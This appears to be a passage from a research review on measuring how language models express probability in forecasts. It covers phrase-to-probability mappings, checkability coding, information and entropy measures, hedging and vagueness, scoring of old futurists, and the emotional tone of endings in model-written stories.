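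The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the human table scored 0.41. A score below 0.5 means that the phrases people consider more confident appeared slightly more often with wrong answers than with right ones. VOCAL raised the score to about 0.6, but reversing the human table's ranking would have given 0.59, so fitting here mainly corrected the direction of a weak signal.

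In five of six comparisons, VOCAL's fitted values also beat two measures that use token probabilities from a single answer. One of the largest gains was with DeepSeek-V3.1 on GSM-Hard, a harder set of mathematics problems, where VOCAL scored 0.715 and the better of the other two scored 0.567. Neither approach was much use on trivia with GPT-4o, where VOCAL scored 0.573 and the better alternative 0.575.

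The values for individual phrases are much less convincing than these totals. Some differ greatly from human readings and from one model or subject to another.

| Phrase | Human table | Fitted to GPT-4o, science | Fitted to GPT-3.5, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.677 | not listed |
| "very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 | not listed |
| "likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 | 0.997 |
| "I think" | 0.63 | 0.710 | 0.908 |
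| "not completely confident" | not listed | not listed | 0.003 |

Duan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that models and people use the words differently. Some of the difference may be real, but it is hard to believe that GPT-4o is always wrong when it writes "likely". With 300 training questions, many phrases will have appeared only a few times, so a single mistake can change a phrase's value a lot. Several unrelated entries for GPT-4o, including "can", "because" and "very likely", have the same value of 0.355, which also suggests that the data barely distinguished them.

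Across three question sets, VOCAL's confidence scores for GPT-4o had an average expected calibration error of 0.131, which fell to 0.028 after a standard correction that converts scores into observed frequencies. The fitted values are useful for ranking answers, but they need this kind of correction before anyone reads them as probabilities. They also apply only when a model is given a list of phrases to use. When asked for an ordinary forecast, it may choose other phrases or use the same ones by default.

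### Whether models use the words as people do

Researchers can ask a model to turn a phrase into a number or a number into a phrase. Only the second task resembles writing a forecast, but most studies have tested the first, which matters mainly when a model serves as the judge.

Large models assign the common phrases probabilities similar to those people assign. When Belem and colleagues gave ten models the sentences about speakers' beliefs, seven matched the human ratings better than an individual person did on average. GPT-4's average reading of a phrase was 4.6 points from the human average, compared with 8.9 for a typical person. But Tang and colleagues found that GPT-4 differed significantly from people on 12 of 17 phrases, including "likely", where the gap was 15 points. The two studies used different sentences and different human data, which may explain some of the difference in their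 results.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* updates the comparison to 2026 with 19 models and 11 phrases. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Between those points, the models gave higher numbers than people did. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. If a model uses the phrases the same way in its own writing, readers will tend to infer a lower probability than the model assigned.

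The same study also tested both directions together. Each model received a number, chose a phrase for it, and in a separate conversation turned that phrase back into a number. GPT-5.5's final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Four small models had average errors above 25 points, which is the error that would result from answering 50 every time. GPT-5.4 nano, one of the four, erred mainly when turning the phrase back into a number.

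Asking a model to explain its rating of a phrase doesn't always make the rating more accurate. When GPT-OSS-20B had to give a reason, it sometimes rated "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how likely the text of the prompt was to occur in ordinary writing. Researchers who use a model to score phrases can check for such errors by including a few phrases with obvious answers.

A more serious problem is that a model judge's own information about a statement may affect how it rates the writer's certainty. Belem and colleagues repeated their test with general-knowledge statements, half true and half false. The six best models rated the same phrases an average of 7.0 points lower when the statement was false, a much larger shift than people showed. For "possible", the difference reached 49.5 points.

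This bias could make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose a language model is used in 2026 to judge forecasts written in 2023, and its training data includes the outcomes. It may rate "possible" as 60% for events that occurred and 30% for events that did not, which would make the wording seem predictive. Researchers can prevent this by replacing each event with one the judge has no information about, as in "It is possible that Maria's boss has two pets". A fixed table also avoids the problem because it assigns a phrase the same probability whatever the event.

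*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) directly tested how nine models put probabilities into words. Each model received 100 numbers at a time, presented as estimates of the probability of an event such as a flood or a cancer. The numbers came from Beta distributions with a known peak, between 0.05 and 0.95, and a known spread. The model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the estimate was. The experiment covered 100 distributions, six subjects and ten settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, with ten repetitions of each.

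Their calibration score measures whether stronger words go with higher numbers. It takes every pair of cases that received different words, finds the share in which the stronger word went with the higher number (ties count as half), and then reduces the result if the model used few of the words:

score = share of pairs in the right order × log(words used) ÷ log(7)

A model that uses only two words, always in the right order, therefore scores no more than 0.36.

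GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and chose the same phrase every time it saw the same input. Qwen3-32B scored 0.78, and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters had the lowest score, 0.18. A model can get the order right and still choose phrases that mean the wrong thing, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared the choices with ranges that experts have set for these phrases. On average, GPT-5.4's choices were 0.08 from the middle of the range, while weaker models' choices were 0.24 to 0.41 away, mostly because they were too strong.

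A model can use probability words as experts do and still be misunderstood by ordinary readers. One source of the ranges was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%. A model that follows this definition may write "likely" for 80%, but the average reader in the table by Duan and colleagues takes the word to mean about 66%. Readers will then underestimate the forecast probability.

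No model scored above 0.40 on the words for uncertainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", even when the prompt stated the peak and the spread directly. The test's design may partly explain the low scores, because even the widest distributions had a standard deviation of only about 0.07, and the models saw one case at a time, with nothing to show that this counted as very uncertain. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the same choices against the variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The result supports the narrower conclusion that models rarely use the strongest words for uncertainty unless they are given something to compare it with.

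These experiments gave the models a probability and a list of words. A model writing a forecast freely has neither, so GPT-5.4's near-perfect result shows that it can match a word to a given probability, but not how it normally chooses between "may" and "probably".

### Choosing a mapping

The right way to map phrases to probabilities depends on whether a study is about how readers understand them or how the model uses them.

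| Purpose | Suitable mapping |
|---|---|
| Estimate what readers infer from thousands of separate claims | Human lookup table, or a trained mapper tested on forecasts |
| Find wording that divides readers | Distribution of human ratings for each phrase |
| Measure the effect of a whole text | Forecasts by people who have read it and people who have not |
| Find out what probability a model has in mind when it writes a word | That model's own choices of words for known numbers |
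| Rank a model's answers by how likely they are to be right | Values fitted to that model's past answers and tested on new ones |

Human readings are the better default for judging published forecasts, because people act on their own interpretation of a word, even if the model uses it for a different probability. In the 1982 study, the middle half of human answers for "likely" ran from 0.55 to 0.85, so a researcher can repeat the analysis at both values. If the forecasts look underconfident at one value and overconfident at the other, the wording is too vague to show which they are.

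Probabilities fitted to outcomes cannot show whether a model's wording misleads people. Suppose 40% of the events a model calls "likely" happen. Fitting would give "likely" a value of 0.40, and the forecasts would appear perfectly calibrated. With 0.655, the value people give the word, the same forecasts are overconfident by about 25 percentage points, which is the error a typical reader would make.

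## Measuring how far a forecast commits itself

A phrase table can turn "likely" into a probability, but that number is of little use if nobody can tell whether the event happened. "AI will transform society" sounds confident, but there is no clear way to check it. "There is a 50% chance that US unemployment will be above 5% in June 2028, on the government's first published figure" is easy to check, even though it expresses more uncertainty.

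### Wording that cannot fail

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, has long complained that pundits avoid this kind of test. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes pundits who present a vivid scenario, very good or very bad, without giving its conditions, time frame or likelihood. He thinks this is rational, because the world is full of surprises and pundits need to keep their followers' trust. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* quotes his joke that he can confidently forecast that aliens "may" attack the Earth tomorrow, since he won't be wrong if they don't.

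One remedy is to have readers estimate the missing probability. *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits* (Tetlock, 2015) describes politically balanced panels that infer what a pundit meant from all the clues in the text. Former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers had written that "the risks tilt heavily toward inflation rates below official targets". The panel took this to mean a probability of 70–99% and settled on 85%, while Tetlock's best forecasters put the probability at 72%. For some phrases, such as "distinct possibility", the panel's range was as wide as 20–80%. Summers's sentence also lacks a date, and a panel that chose one would be writing part of the forecast itself.

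### Coding each prediction

A coding scheme records which parts of a testable forecast the text includes. Raters fill in five fields for each prediction and leave a field empty if the text doesn't give that information.

| Field | What the rater looks for |
|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen, and to whom or what |
| Threshold | How much of it counts, by which measure and whose figures |
| Date | The day or year by which it has to happen |
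| Conditions | Anything that has to be true before the prediction applies |
| Probability | A number, a probability word or a flat assertion |

In the sample passage about AI in 2030, only the first sentence has a date, and no prediction has a threshold.

| Event | Threshold | Date | Conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates software engineering | None ("much of") | 2030 | None | "could" |
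| AI causes job losses | None ("some regions") | None | None | "likely" |
| A serious accident involving AI | None ("serious") | None | None | "possible" |
| Humanity flourishes | None | None | "thoughtful governance" | "probably" |

The condition in the last row makes the prediction harder to refute. If humanity fails to flourish, the writer can reply that its governance was not thoughtful enough. A condition makes a forecast more committed only if a stranger can also check whether the condition was met, as with "if Congress passes the bill by March".

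It is safer to call a prediction checkable only if its event, threshold and date are all clear, along with any condition. Adding up the filled fields to get a score would be misleading, because one gap can make the others useless. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives examples from a collection of old forecasts. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is precise enough to judge. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 has clear dates, but it is unclear how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable.

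The threshold field includes the source of the figures because even a precise forecast can be hard to settle. Muehlhauser cites a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and older.

Muehlhauser also points out that a vague forecast can still be clearly true or false if every reasonable reading leads to the same judgement. "Job losses are likely in some regions" may be an example, since most readers would count it as true after a few hundred redundancies in two cities. Raters can label such predictions "checkable on any reading", but many of them are checkable only because they were almost bound to come true.

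### Who vouches for the event

The probability field can be hard to fill in when a prediction is inside another statement. Linguists study this as event factuality, the degree to which a text presents an event as real. FactBank, a collection of news reports that Saurí and Pustejovsky annotated in 2009, labels events as certain, probable or possible, and as happening or not happening. It also records whose view each label represents. In "The bank predicts a recession", the writer reports the bank's prediction without endorsing it. Forecasts full of such sentences may look bold even though they contain none of the model's own predictions.

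Negation and questions cause similar problems. The CommitmentBank (de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019) contains 1,200 short passages in which a verb such as "know" or "think" introduces a clause within a negation, a question, a conditional or the scope of a modal word. Readers rated how sure the writer was that the clause was true, from −3 to 3. "Investors don't realise that AI will replace analysts" implies that AI will replace them, whereas "Investors don't think that AI will replace analysts" leaves this open. A rater who treats the two sentences alike will record the wrong probability for one of them.

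"Commitment" in the CommitmentBank means how strongly the writer believes a claim, so "AI will transform society" would get a high rating even though nobody can check it. These annotation schemes help with the probability field, and FactBank also helps with attributions, but they don't measure the threshold or the date.

### Information beyond the base rate

A checkable forecast may still say very little. "The sun will rise tomorrow" has a clear event and date, but everyone already expects it. One way to measure how much a forecast adds is to compare its probability p with a base rate b, the probability that an informed person would have given without reading it:

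information = p × log₂(p ÷ b) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) ÷ (1 − b))

The result is in bits. It is zero when the forecast equals the base rate and grows as the two move apart.

| Forecast | Base rate | Information, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.53 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.03 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 50% | 5% | 1.20 |

The last row shows why distance from 50% is a poor measure of commitment. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance to something that usually happens 5% of the time is making a strong claim.

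The result depends heavily on the base rate. If the researcher had used 10% instead of 5% in the last row, the information would have been 0.74 bits. Muehlhauser suggests judging how hard forecasts were against a simple baseline, either a poll of educated people at the time or a straight-line continuation of the past trend. He notes that old forecasts seldom come with either. Anyone collecting forecasts from a model now can collect a baseline at the same time, before reading what the model wrote.

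This formula measures how much a forecast claims, so a reckless forecaster scores well on it. A second calculation, after the outcome, shows whether the claim was justified. Lawson (2026), in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, a paper on scoring weather forecasts, uses the following version:

information gain = log₂(forecast's probability for what happened ÷ baseline's probability for what happened)

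Against a base rate of 50%, a forecast of 90% gains 0.85 bits if the event happens and loses 2.32 bits if it doesn't. If nine in ten such forecasts come true, the average gain is 0.53 bits, which is the gain that a 90% forecast implies. If only half come true, the average loss is 0.74 bits. A flat assertion counted as 100% would lose an infinite amount if it were wrong, so Lawson never lets a converted probability fall below 1%.

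### Spread over scenarios

Models often answer a question about the future with several scenarios instead of one prediction. Entropy measures how evenly the forecaster spreads the weights w over them:

entropy = −Σ w × log₂(w)

Three equally weighted scenarios have an entropy of 1.58 bits, the maximum for three. Weights of 80%, 10% and 10% have a lower entropy, 0.92 bits, because the forecaster has mostly settled on one scenario. If the text gives no weights, the researcher can ask for them in a separate conversation. Assuming equal weights would make the model look as uncommitted as possible.

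Entropy also depends on how the forecaster divides the future into scenarios. If the forecaster splits the 80% scenario into two versions with 40% each, the entropy rises to 1.72 bits, even though the forecaster's opinion about the original three hasn't changed. Comparing models therefore requires a fixed list of scenarios, each of which must pass the same checkability test as a single prediction. Giving 80% to "AI continues to advance, with both benefits and challenges" produces a low entropy but excludes almost nothing.

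### Lowering the risk of error by saying less

A writer who is unsure can add a hedge or make a vaguer claim without one. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) presents a method for making claims vaguer. If a model's most likely answer for the largest city in the United States is Los Angeles, it might say "possibly Los Angeles", which is wrong. With this method, it says that the largest city is on the coast, which is true of New York and needs no hedge.

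The researchers ask a model the same question 100 times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. Starting from the most frequent answer, they build larger and larger sets by adding the answers closest in meaning. If the most frequent answer for the date of Brexit is 2020, they add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because a set of neighbouring dates is easier to describe. For each set, a model writes a statement that covers the answers inside the set and excludes those outside it. For example, "a coastal city" covers Los Angeles and New York but excludes Chicago.

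In the last step, Jiang and colleagues set how vague a statement should be. They use questions with known answers to find what share of the 100 samples it must cover to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use past errors to guarantee a maximum error rate on new cases of the same kind.

In one example, a model was asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born. Its first answer, Kiev, was wrong, and so was "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine". The model made the statement correct by removing "central or eastern". On a set of hard factual questions, a small Llama 3 model using this method got a larger share of its statements right than GPT-4o, which answered 38.2% correctly. The grading accepted any relevant statement consistent with the right answer, however general. Informativeness,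 measured separately, fell steadily as accuracy rose, so the model was trading detail for accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues ran their tests on factual questions, not forecasts. The guarantee would be weaker for forecasts because it assumes that new questions resemble the ones used for calibration, and questions about 2030 may not resemble those already resolved. But any forecaster can make the same trade, and counting hedges does not detect it. The forecasts below are invented examples with assumed base rates, and flat assertions count as 100% probability.

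| Forecast for the end of 2030 | Hedges | Base rate | Information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will write 90% of new code at German banks" | 0 | 25% | 2.00 |
| "AI will write over half of new code at German banks" | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| "AI will play a part in programming at German banks" | 0 | 99% | 0.01 |
| "There is perhaps a 60% chance that AI will write 90% of new code at German banks" | 1 | 25% | 0.40 |

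A score that rewards forecasts for having fewer hedges would rank the hedged forecast last, even though it is far more informative than the unhedged claim that AI will play a part. A model trained on such a score could learn to replace "may" with generalities. Any score that penalises hedges therefore also needs to penalise vagueness.

Vagueness is sometimes justified. If a model can't tell which city is right, "a coastal city" is more honest than "Los Angeles". But "a coastal city" also sounds certain and leaves out the model's best guess, which "possibly Los Angeles" would give the reader.

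### Scoring "could happen"

A prediction that something "could happen" is difficult to score because it isn't wrong if the event doesn't happen. The phrase tables give it a value near 50%, and readers tend to interpret it that way, but the writer may have meant only that the event is possible. Lawson's paper uses possibility theory, a branch of mathematics that handles this weaker meaning.

In possibility theory, each outcome gets a value from 0 (ruled out) to 1 (fully plausible), and the values don't have to add up to 1. The necessity of an event is one minus the possibility of its most plausible alternative. When at least one outcome has a value of 1, the event's probability lies between its necessity and its possibility. "A serious accident could happen" leaves both an accident and no accident fully plausible, so each has a possibility of 1. The necessity of an accident is therefore 0,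 and any probability from 0 to 100% is consistent with the sentence.

Lawson scores such forecasts with several numbers, of which the support margin is the most useful here. To compute it, the researcher rescales the values so that the highest is 1, then subtracts the average across all outcomes from the value of the outcome that occurred. A bare "could happen" gives both outcomes a value of 1, so the average is also 1 and the margin is 0 whichever outcome occurs.

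"Could" statements are more informative when together they list every outcome the forecast allows. Suppose a forecast lists five ways a trade dispute could end and rules out a sixth, war. The margin is 1 − 5/6, or 0.17, if one of the five occurs, and −0.83 if war breaks out. The rater has to be sure that the text excludes any outcome missing from the list, because most lists of scenarios in ordinary prose are only examples.

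Lawson also converts possibilities into probabilities by dividing each value by their total. For a bare "could happen" this gives 50%, but the figure depends on how the rater lists the outcomes. If the rater lists "minor accident", "major accident" and "no accident" as all fully possible, each gets a third, and the probability of an accident rises to 67%. Reporting bare "could" statements as a separate share of the predictions is better than scoring them on a number produced this way.

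The theory may be more useful for disclaimers. If a forecaster has little evidence for any outcome, the highest value they assign can be below 1, and Lawson calls the shortfall ignorance. A forecaster who gives 0.5 to an accident and 0.5 to no accident has an ignorance of 0.5. After conversion, each outcome gets 25% and the remaining 50% goes to "unsure", which can never come true and so lowers the score. The "unsure" share distinguishes a forecaster who has good evidence for even odds from one who has no idea, whereas a plain 50% could mean either. Nobody has established how much ignorance readers infer from "considerable uncertainty remains". Lawson's demonstration uses 800 days of synthetic weather forecasts.

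Lawson calls the highest possibility value "commitment". By that definition, a forecaster who considers every outcome fully plausible is completely committed, although the forecast rules nothing out. Researchers who borrow the method need to distinguish this meaning of commitment from how checkable a forecast is.

### Scoring old futurists from their prose

Several projects have tried to grade predictions that futurists published decades ago in ordinary prose, much like the forecasts that models write now. In 2022 the technology writer Dan Luu tried to grade eight people from Wikipedia's list of futurists but could give only three a score: Patrick Dixon (10% correct), Ray Kurzweil (7%) and Michio Kaku (3%). John Naisbitt's predictions were too vague to score, and so were most of Alvin Toffler's. The other three had made too few predictions or had written mostly about future dates. Luu also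 left out "quite a few" of Kaku's predictions because Kaku had written only that something "may" happen.

Luu nevertheless thought that Naisbitt had a better sense of the general direction of events than most of the others. A forecast that can't be scored can still be useful to a reader. But Luu adds that making a vague prediction sound roughly right is much easier than getting a precise one right, so the two kinds of success aren't comparable.

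In a larger project, which Karnofsky requested, the consultancy Arb Research looked at the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results, which cover predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Share ambiguous or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 21% |
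| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 15% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 10% |

These shares don't count the vague predictions, because the category includes near misses, which were clear enough to judge, and omits many vague predictions that the scorers still marked right or wrong. Most had no clear date, so Arb usually filled one in, using the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Arb's spreadsheet has separate columns for the target year and the imputed year. A study of model forecasts needs to separate them too, because otherwise the dates that scorers fill in will make the model's forecasts look more definite than they were.

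Almost all of these predictions would fail a stricter standard. Luu quotes Arb's own remark that the predictions are "usually very vague" and that almost none name a year, a technology and a measure. Luu also objects that Arb marked a prediction that something "may well" happen as unambiguously right. The score also depends on how the scorer treats ambiguous predictions. Karnofsky excludes them and gets 44% correct for Asimov, but counting them all as misses would give 35%.

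In Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*, volunteers judged just over 10% of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 impossible to decide. Open Philanthropy (2017) reviewed an assessment of Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 100 technology forecasts for the year 2000, in which eight experts rated the forecasts on a five-point scale and judged about 45% accurate. The review does not count the vague forecasts but describes many as ambiguous, including "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". Across these and the earlier projects, the share too vague to score runs from about a tenth to nearly all, depending mainly on how much missing detail the scorers are willing to fill in.

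A hit rate should always appear next to the share of predictions that raters could check. Suppose one model makes 100 predictions, of which 20 are checkable, and 16 of those come true. Another model also makes 100, of which 80 are checkable, and 56 of those come true. The first model has the higher hit rate, 80% compared with 70%, but the second made more than three times as many correct checkable predictions.

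Language models can do some of this work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used OpenAI's o1 to extract and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. It found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. The number of predictions it extracted varied between runs from 12 to 17, and with the older GPT-4o from 6 to 17. Spicer had told the model to make the predictions as specific as possible, and they came out more specific than Arb's. That instruction would spoil a study of commitment, because the model would add thresholds and dates that the forecaster left out. The prompt should instead tell the model to copy the exact words of the text and leave a field empty when the text doesn't give that information.

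## Scoring the tone of endings

The sample passage warns of job losses and a serious accident, then ends with the sentence "With thoughtful governance, humanity will probably flourish." Nobody can check that sentence, but it may be the one a reader remembers. Many model answers about the future end with similar optimism. To measure how often models write such endings, and whether people write them as often, a researcher needs a score for tone and a definition of an ending.

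### Word lists, classifiers and judges

Sentiment analysis is the automatic scoring of how positive or negative a text is, a property that psychologists call valence. The simplest tools look up each word in a list of ratings. The NRC VAD lexicon, for example, gives about 20,000 English words a valence from 0 to 1. VADER, another common tool, adds rules for negation and emphasis. A very simple score is enough to show the main weakness of such lists:

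score = (positive words − negative words) ÷ all words

A scenario about an averted disaster might end: "The attack failed. Nobody died, the virus never spread, and the war that everyone feared did not come." A typical word list would count six of the 18 words as negative ("attack", "failed", "died", "virus", "war" and "feared") and none as positive, for a score of −0.33, although everything in the ending is good news. The opposite error occurs with "The smiling president won a glorious victory, and grateful crowds cheered the end of free elections", which has seven positive words out of 16 and scores 0.44. Negation rules can reverse "died" after "nobody", but they don't correct the score for "the attack failed", which is good news but contains two negative words and no negation. Scenarios about AI risk often describe threats that someone averts, so a word list may give their happy endings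 negative scores.

One remedy is to score how the characters feel. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose three adjectives for the main character's emotions in each sentence of a story, then looked up the adjectives in the NRC lexicon. After a failed attack, the adjectives might include "relieved". Forecasts rarely have a main character, so a researcher would have to ask how the people affected would feel. Shareholders and translators, for example, may feel differently about the same automation.

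Trained classifiers read whole sentences. *All Stories Are One Story* (2025), a study of computer-game stories, used one that estimates the probability p of each of 27 emotions. It ignores probabilities below 0.1, gives each remaining emotion a value v of 1, 0 or −1, and adds up the products:

valence = Σ p × v

A sentence with relief at 0.5 and fear at 0.3 scores 0.2.

Classifiers of this kind can be unreliable on specific emotions such as optimism. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted one to fiction and tested it on 1,000 sentences that GPT-5.5 had labelled. It found 5 of the 12 sentences labelled "optimism", and only one in five of the sentences it classified as optimistic had that label. It did better on broad families of emotion, where its agreement with human annotators reached a kappa of 0.68. It is therefore safer to score endings on a positive-to-negative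 scale than to count "optimistic" sentences.

Classifier errors also tend to shrink measured differences. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, a true gap of about 20 percentage points between human and model text appeared as a gap of 10. That result assumes the classifier makes the same kinds of error on both kinds of text. Researchers have to check this assumption, as they do with a model judge.

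A model judge can answer questions about a text's events as well as its wording. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to answer 304 fixed questions about each of 61,608 stories, such as whether the main conflict ends through external action or inner acceptance. Its answers were consistent over five runs (Krippendorff's alpha 0.90) and agreed well with people's on a sample of 240 (kappa 0.84). A researcher would still have to validate the judge on forecasts, because it is harder to say how the story ends when the text is an essay with four possible futures.

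### Arcs and lift

Scores for successive parts of a text, plotted in order, form an arc. To compare texts of different lengths, Tian and colleagues placed sentence i of a text with N sentences at position i ÷ N, drew a smooth curve through each text's scores, and averaged the curves. An average curve can hide the individual arcs, since equal numbers of rising and falling arcs can average to a flat line. Calculating a number for each text before averaging is safer.

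For endings, that number can be the lift:

lift = score of the ending − average score of the rest

The researcher has to define the ending before scoring anything, because trying several definitions and reporting the largest lift would exaggerate the result. The last paragraph suits essays with a conclusion, while the last tenth of the words suits scenarios, whose final paragraph may be a single line. In a very short text, the last sentence has to serve as the ending. Suppose a rater scores the four sentences of the sample passage 0, −0.5, −0.7 and 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. The first three average −0.4, so the lift is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0.

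The ending's own tone score should be reported alongside the lift, because the lift only measures how the tone changes. A text that is cheerful throughout has no lift, and a grim text with a neutral ending has a positive lift even without any hopeful words.

Endings are short, so their scores are noisy. In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026), where people and a model took turns writing a story, the model's turns had an average valence of 0.004 and the people's −0.089. The standard deviation across turns was about 0.40 for both. If endings varied as much, the difference between the averages of 100 model endings and 100 human ones would have a standard error of about 0.06, too large to detect a gap of 0.09 reliably.

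### Wording, outcome and probability

A high score for an ending may reflect cheerful wording, a good outcome, or the writer's belief that the good outcome is probable. These do not always occur together, as the following endings show. All but the last are invented for comparison.

| Ending | Wording | Outcome described | Probability given to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deaths from malaria will almost certainly halve" | Grim | Good | High |
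| "A cure for dementia would be a joy and a triumph, but we will probably not find one" | Mostly cheerful | Good | Low |
| "Delighted generals will soon celebrate a brilliant new nerve gas" | Cheerful | Bad | High |
| "With thoughtful governance, humanity will probably flourish" | Cheerful | Good | High if governance is thoughtful, otherwise not stated |

The sample passage's last sentence would do well on any sentiment score, but it leaves open how probable thoughtful governance is. The probability that humanity flourishes is

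P(flourish) = P(thoughtful governance) × 0.68 + P(careless governance) × P(flourish despite it)

where 0.68 is the value for "probably" in the table by Duan and colleagues. Suppose the chance of flourishing despite careless governance is 10%. A writer who gives thoughtful governance a 90% chance then expects humanity to flourish with a probability of 62%. For a writer who gives it 20%, the figure is 22%. Both could write the sentence honestly, although the second expects things to go badly.

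Measuring an ending's wording, outcome and probability separately avoids confusing them. A classifier can score the tone of the wording, but a tone score can't show whether the probability is too high. Raters can label the outcome as welcome or unwelcome from a plain restatement, such as "Humanity flourishes", without seeing the original sentence. A table that maps phrases such as "likely" to numbers can supply the probability, with any condition recorded next to it.

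### Happy endings in model fiction

Most evidence on how models end texts comes from stories. Tian and colleagues collected 819 Wikipedia plot summaries of recent films, leaving out well-known ones, and changed the names. GPT-4 then wrote its own summary for each film using the title, genre and opening situation. For each of 440 summaries, three people with training in English or story analysis classified the arc, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.62. The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which GPT-4 had to write a story with a particular arc.

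| Arc | Human stories | GPT-4 stories | GPT-4's success when asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise | 4.4% | 13.0% | 57% |
| Gradual fall | 14.6% | 1.3% | 33% |
| Fall, rise, fall | 9.3% | 1.7% | 64% |

More than half of GPT-4's stories followed a fourth arc, in which the hero gets into trouble and out again. This was also the most common arc among the human stories. The main characters' emotions were more positive in GPT-4's stories than in the human stories, and the gap widened from the middle to the end.

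Tian and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 struggles with arcs that go badly, but their figures support this only for the gradual fall. Of the seven arcs they tested, GPT-4 succeeded on average 55% of the time for the three that end in a fall and 54% for the four that end in a rise. It could write an unhappy ending about as well as a happy one, but seldom did so unless asked. They tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so these figures don't describe current models.

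Rettberg and Wigers (2025) found a similar pattern in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, though with weaker comparisons. They sent gpt-4o-mini the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential American story" and its equivalent for 235 other countries, 50 times each. In most of the 11,800 stories, someone in a small town settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition and organising a community event. The study used only one small model and one prompt, and it had no human stories written to the same prompt.

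Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, compared stories written by models with stories written by people. They cut science-fiction stories into short pieces, had a classifier label each piece as positive or negative, and marked two characters' relationship as positive if they appeared together mostly in positive pieces. On a scale from −1 to 1, relationships averaged 0.24 to 0.66 in the stories of four models and −0.06 in the human stories. The human stories came from Project Gutenberg, which holds mostly old, out-of-copyright books, so the gap also reflects a change in literary taste.

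The type of model may also affect tone. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) used VADER to score simulated chats and found them more positive overall than human chats. But chats from the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were significantly less positive than those from the other models, and o3's were closest to the human chats.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that fiction by newer models is more flat and tidy than happy. Li and colleagues cut short stories from *The New Yorker* at four points each and had versions of the open model OLMo 32B continue them. One version had been trained only to predict text, while the others had also gone through successive stages of the training that turns such a model into an assistant. The table shows the percentage of sentences in each family of emotion.

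| Emotion | Human authors | Before assistant training | After all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 7.7 |
| Threat or anxiety | 8.0 | 2.1 | 10.3 |
| Sadness or loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth or affection | 6.4 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 45.1 |

Tian and colleagues suggested that training on human preferences pushes models towards a positive stance. The OLMo results support this only in part. Training made the continuations warmer, but not as warm as the human text, and it raised sadness above the human level. It replaced anger and disgust mainly with neutral narration. The percentages are indirect evidence about endings because they cover whole continuations, and only the latest cut limits the continuation to the last tenth of a story.

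Russell and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They wrote prompts based on 10,272 published stories and gave them to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' stories ended through inner understanding or acceptance 47% of the time, compared with 27% for the human originals. A narrator commented on the theme in 77% of the models' stories and 52% of the human ones. None of the 30 features that most consistently distinguished the models' stories from the human ones measured whether the ending was happy. Gemini 3 Flash's stories had both the tidiest endings and the bleakest settings.

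An ending can bring resolution without being happy, as when a widow comes to terms with a death. The final line of the sample passage may do the same by ending a list of worries with a lesson about governance. If so, hopeful endings in forecasts come partly from a habit of closing with a lesson, and a researcher should also find lessons at the end of gloomy forecasts.

### Scenarios about AI have had little study

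Very little research has scored the tone of scenarios that models write about the future, and even less has looked at their endings. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) reports a wider gap in research on generating stories, which has lagged in exploring non-fiction.

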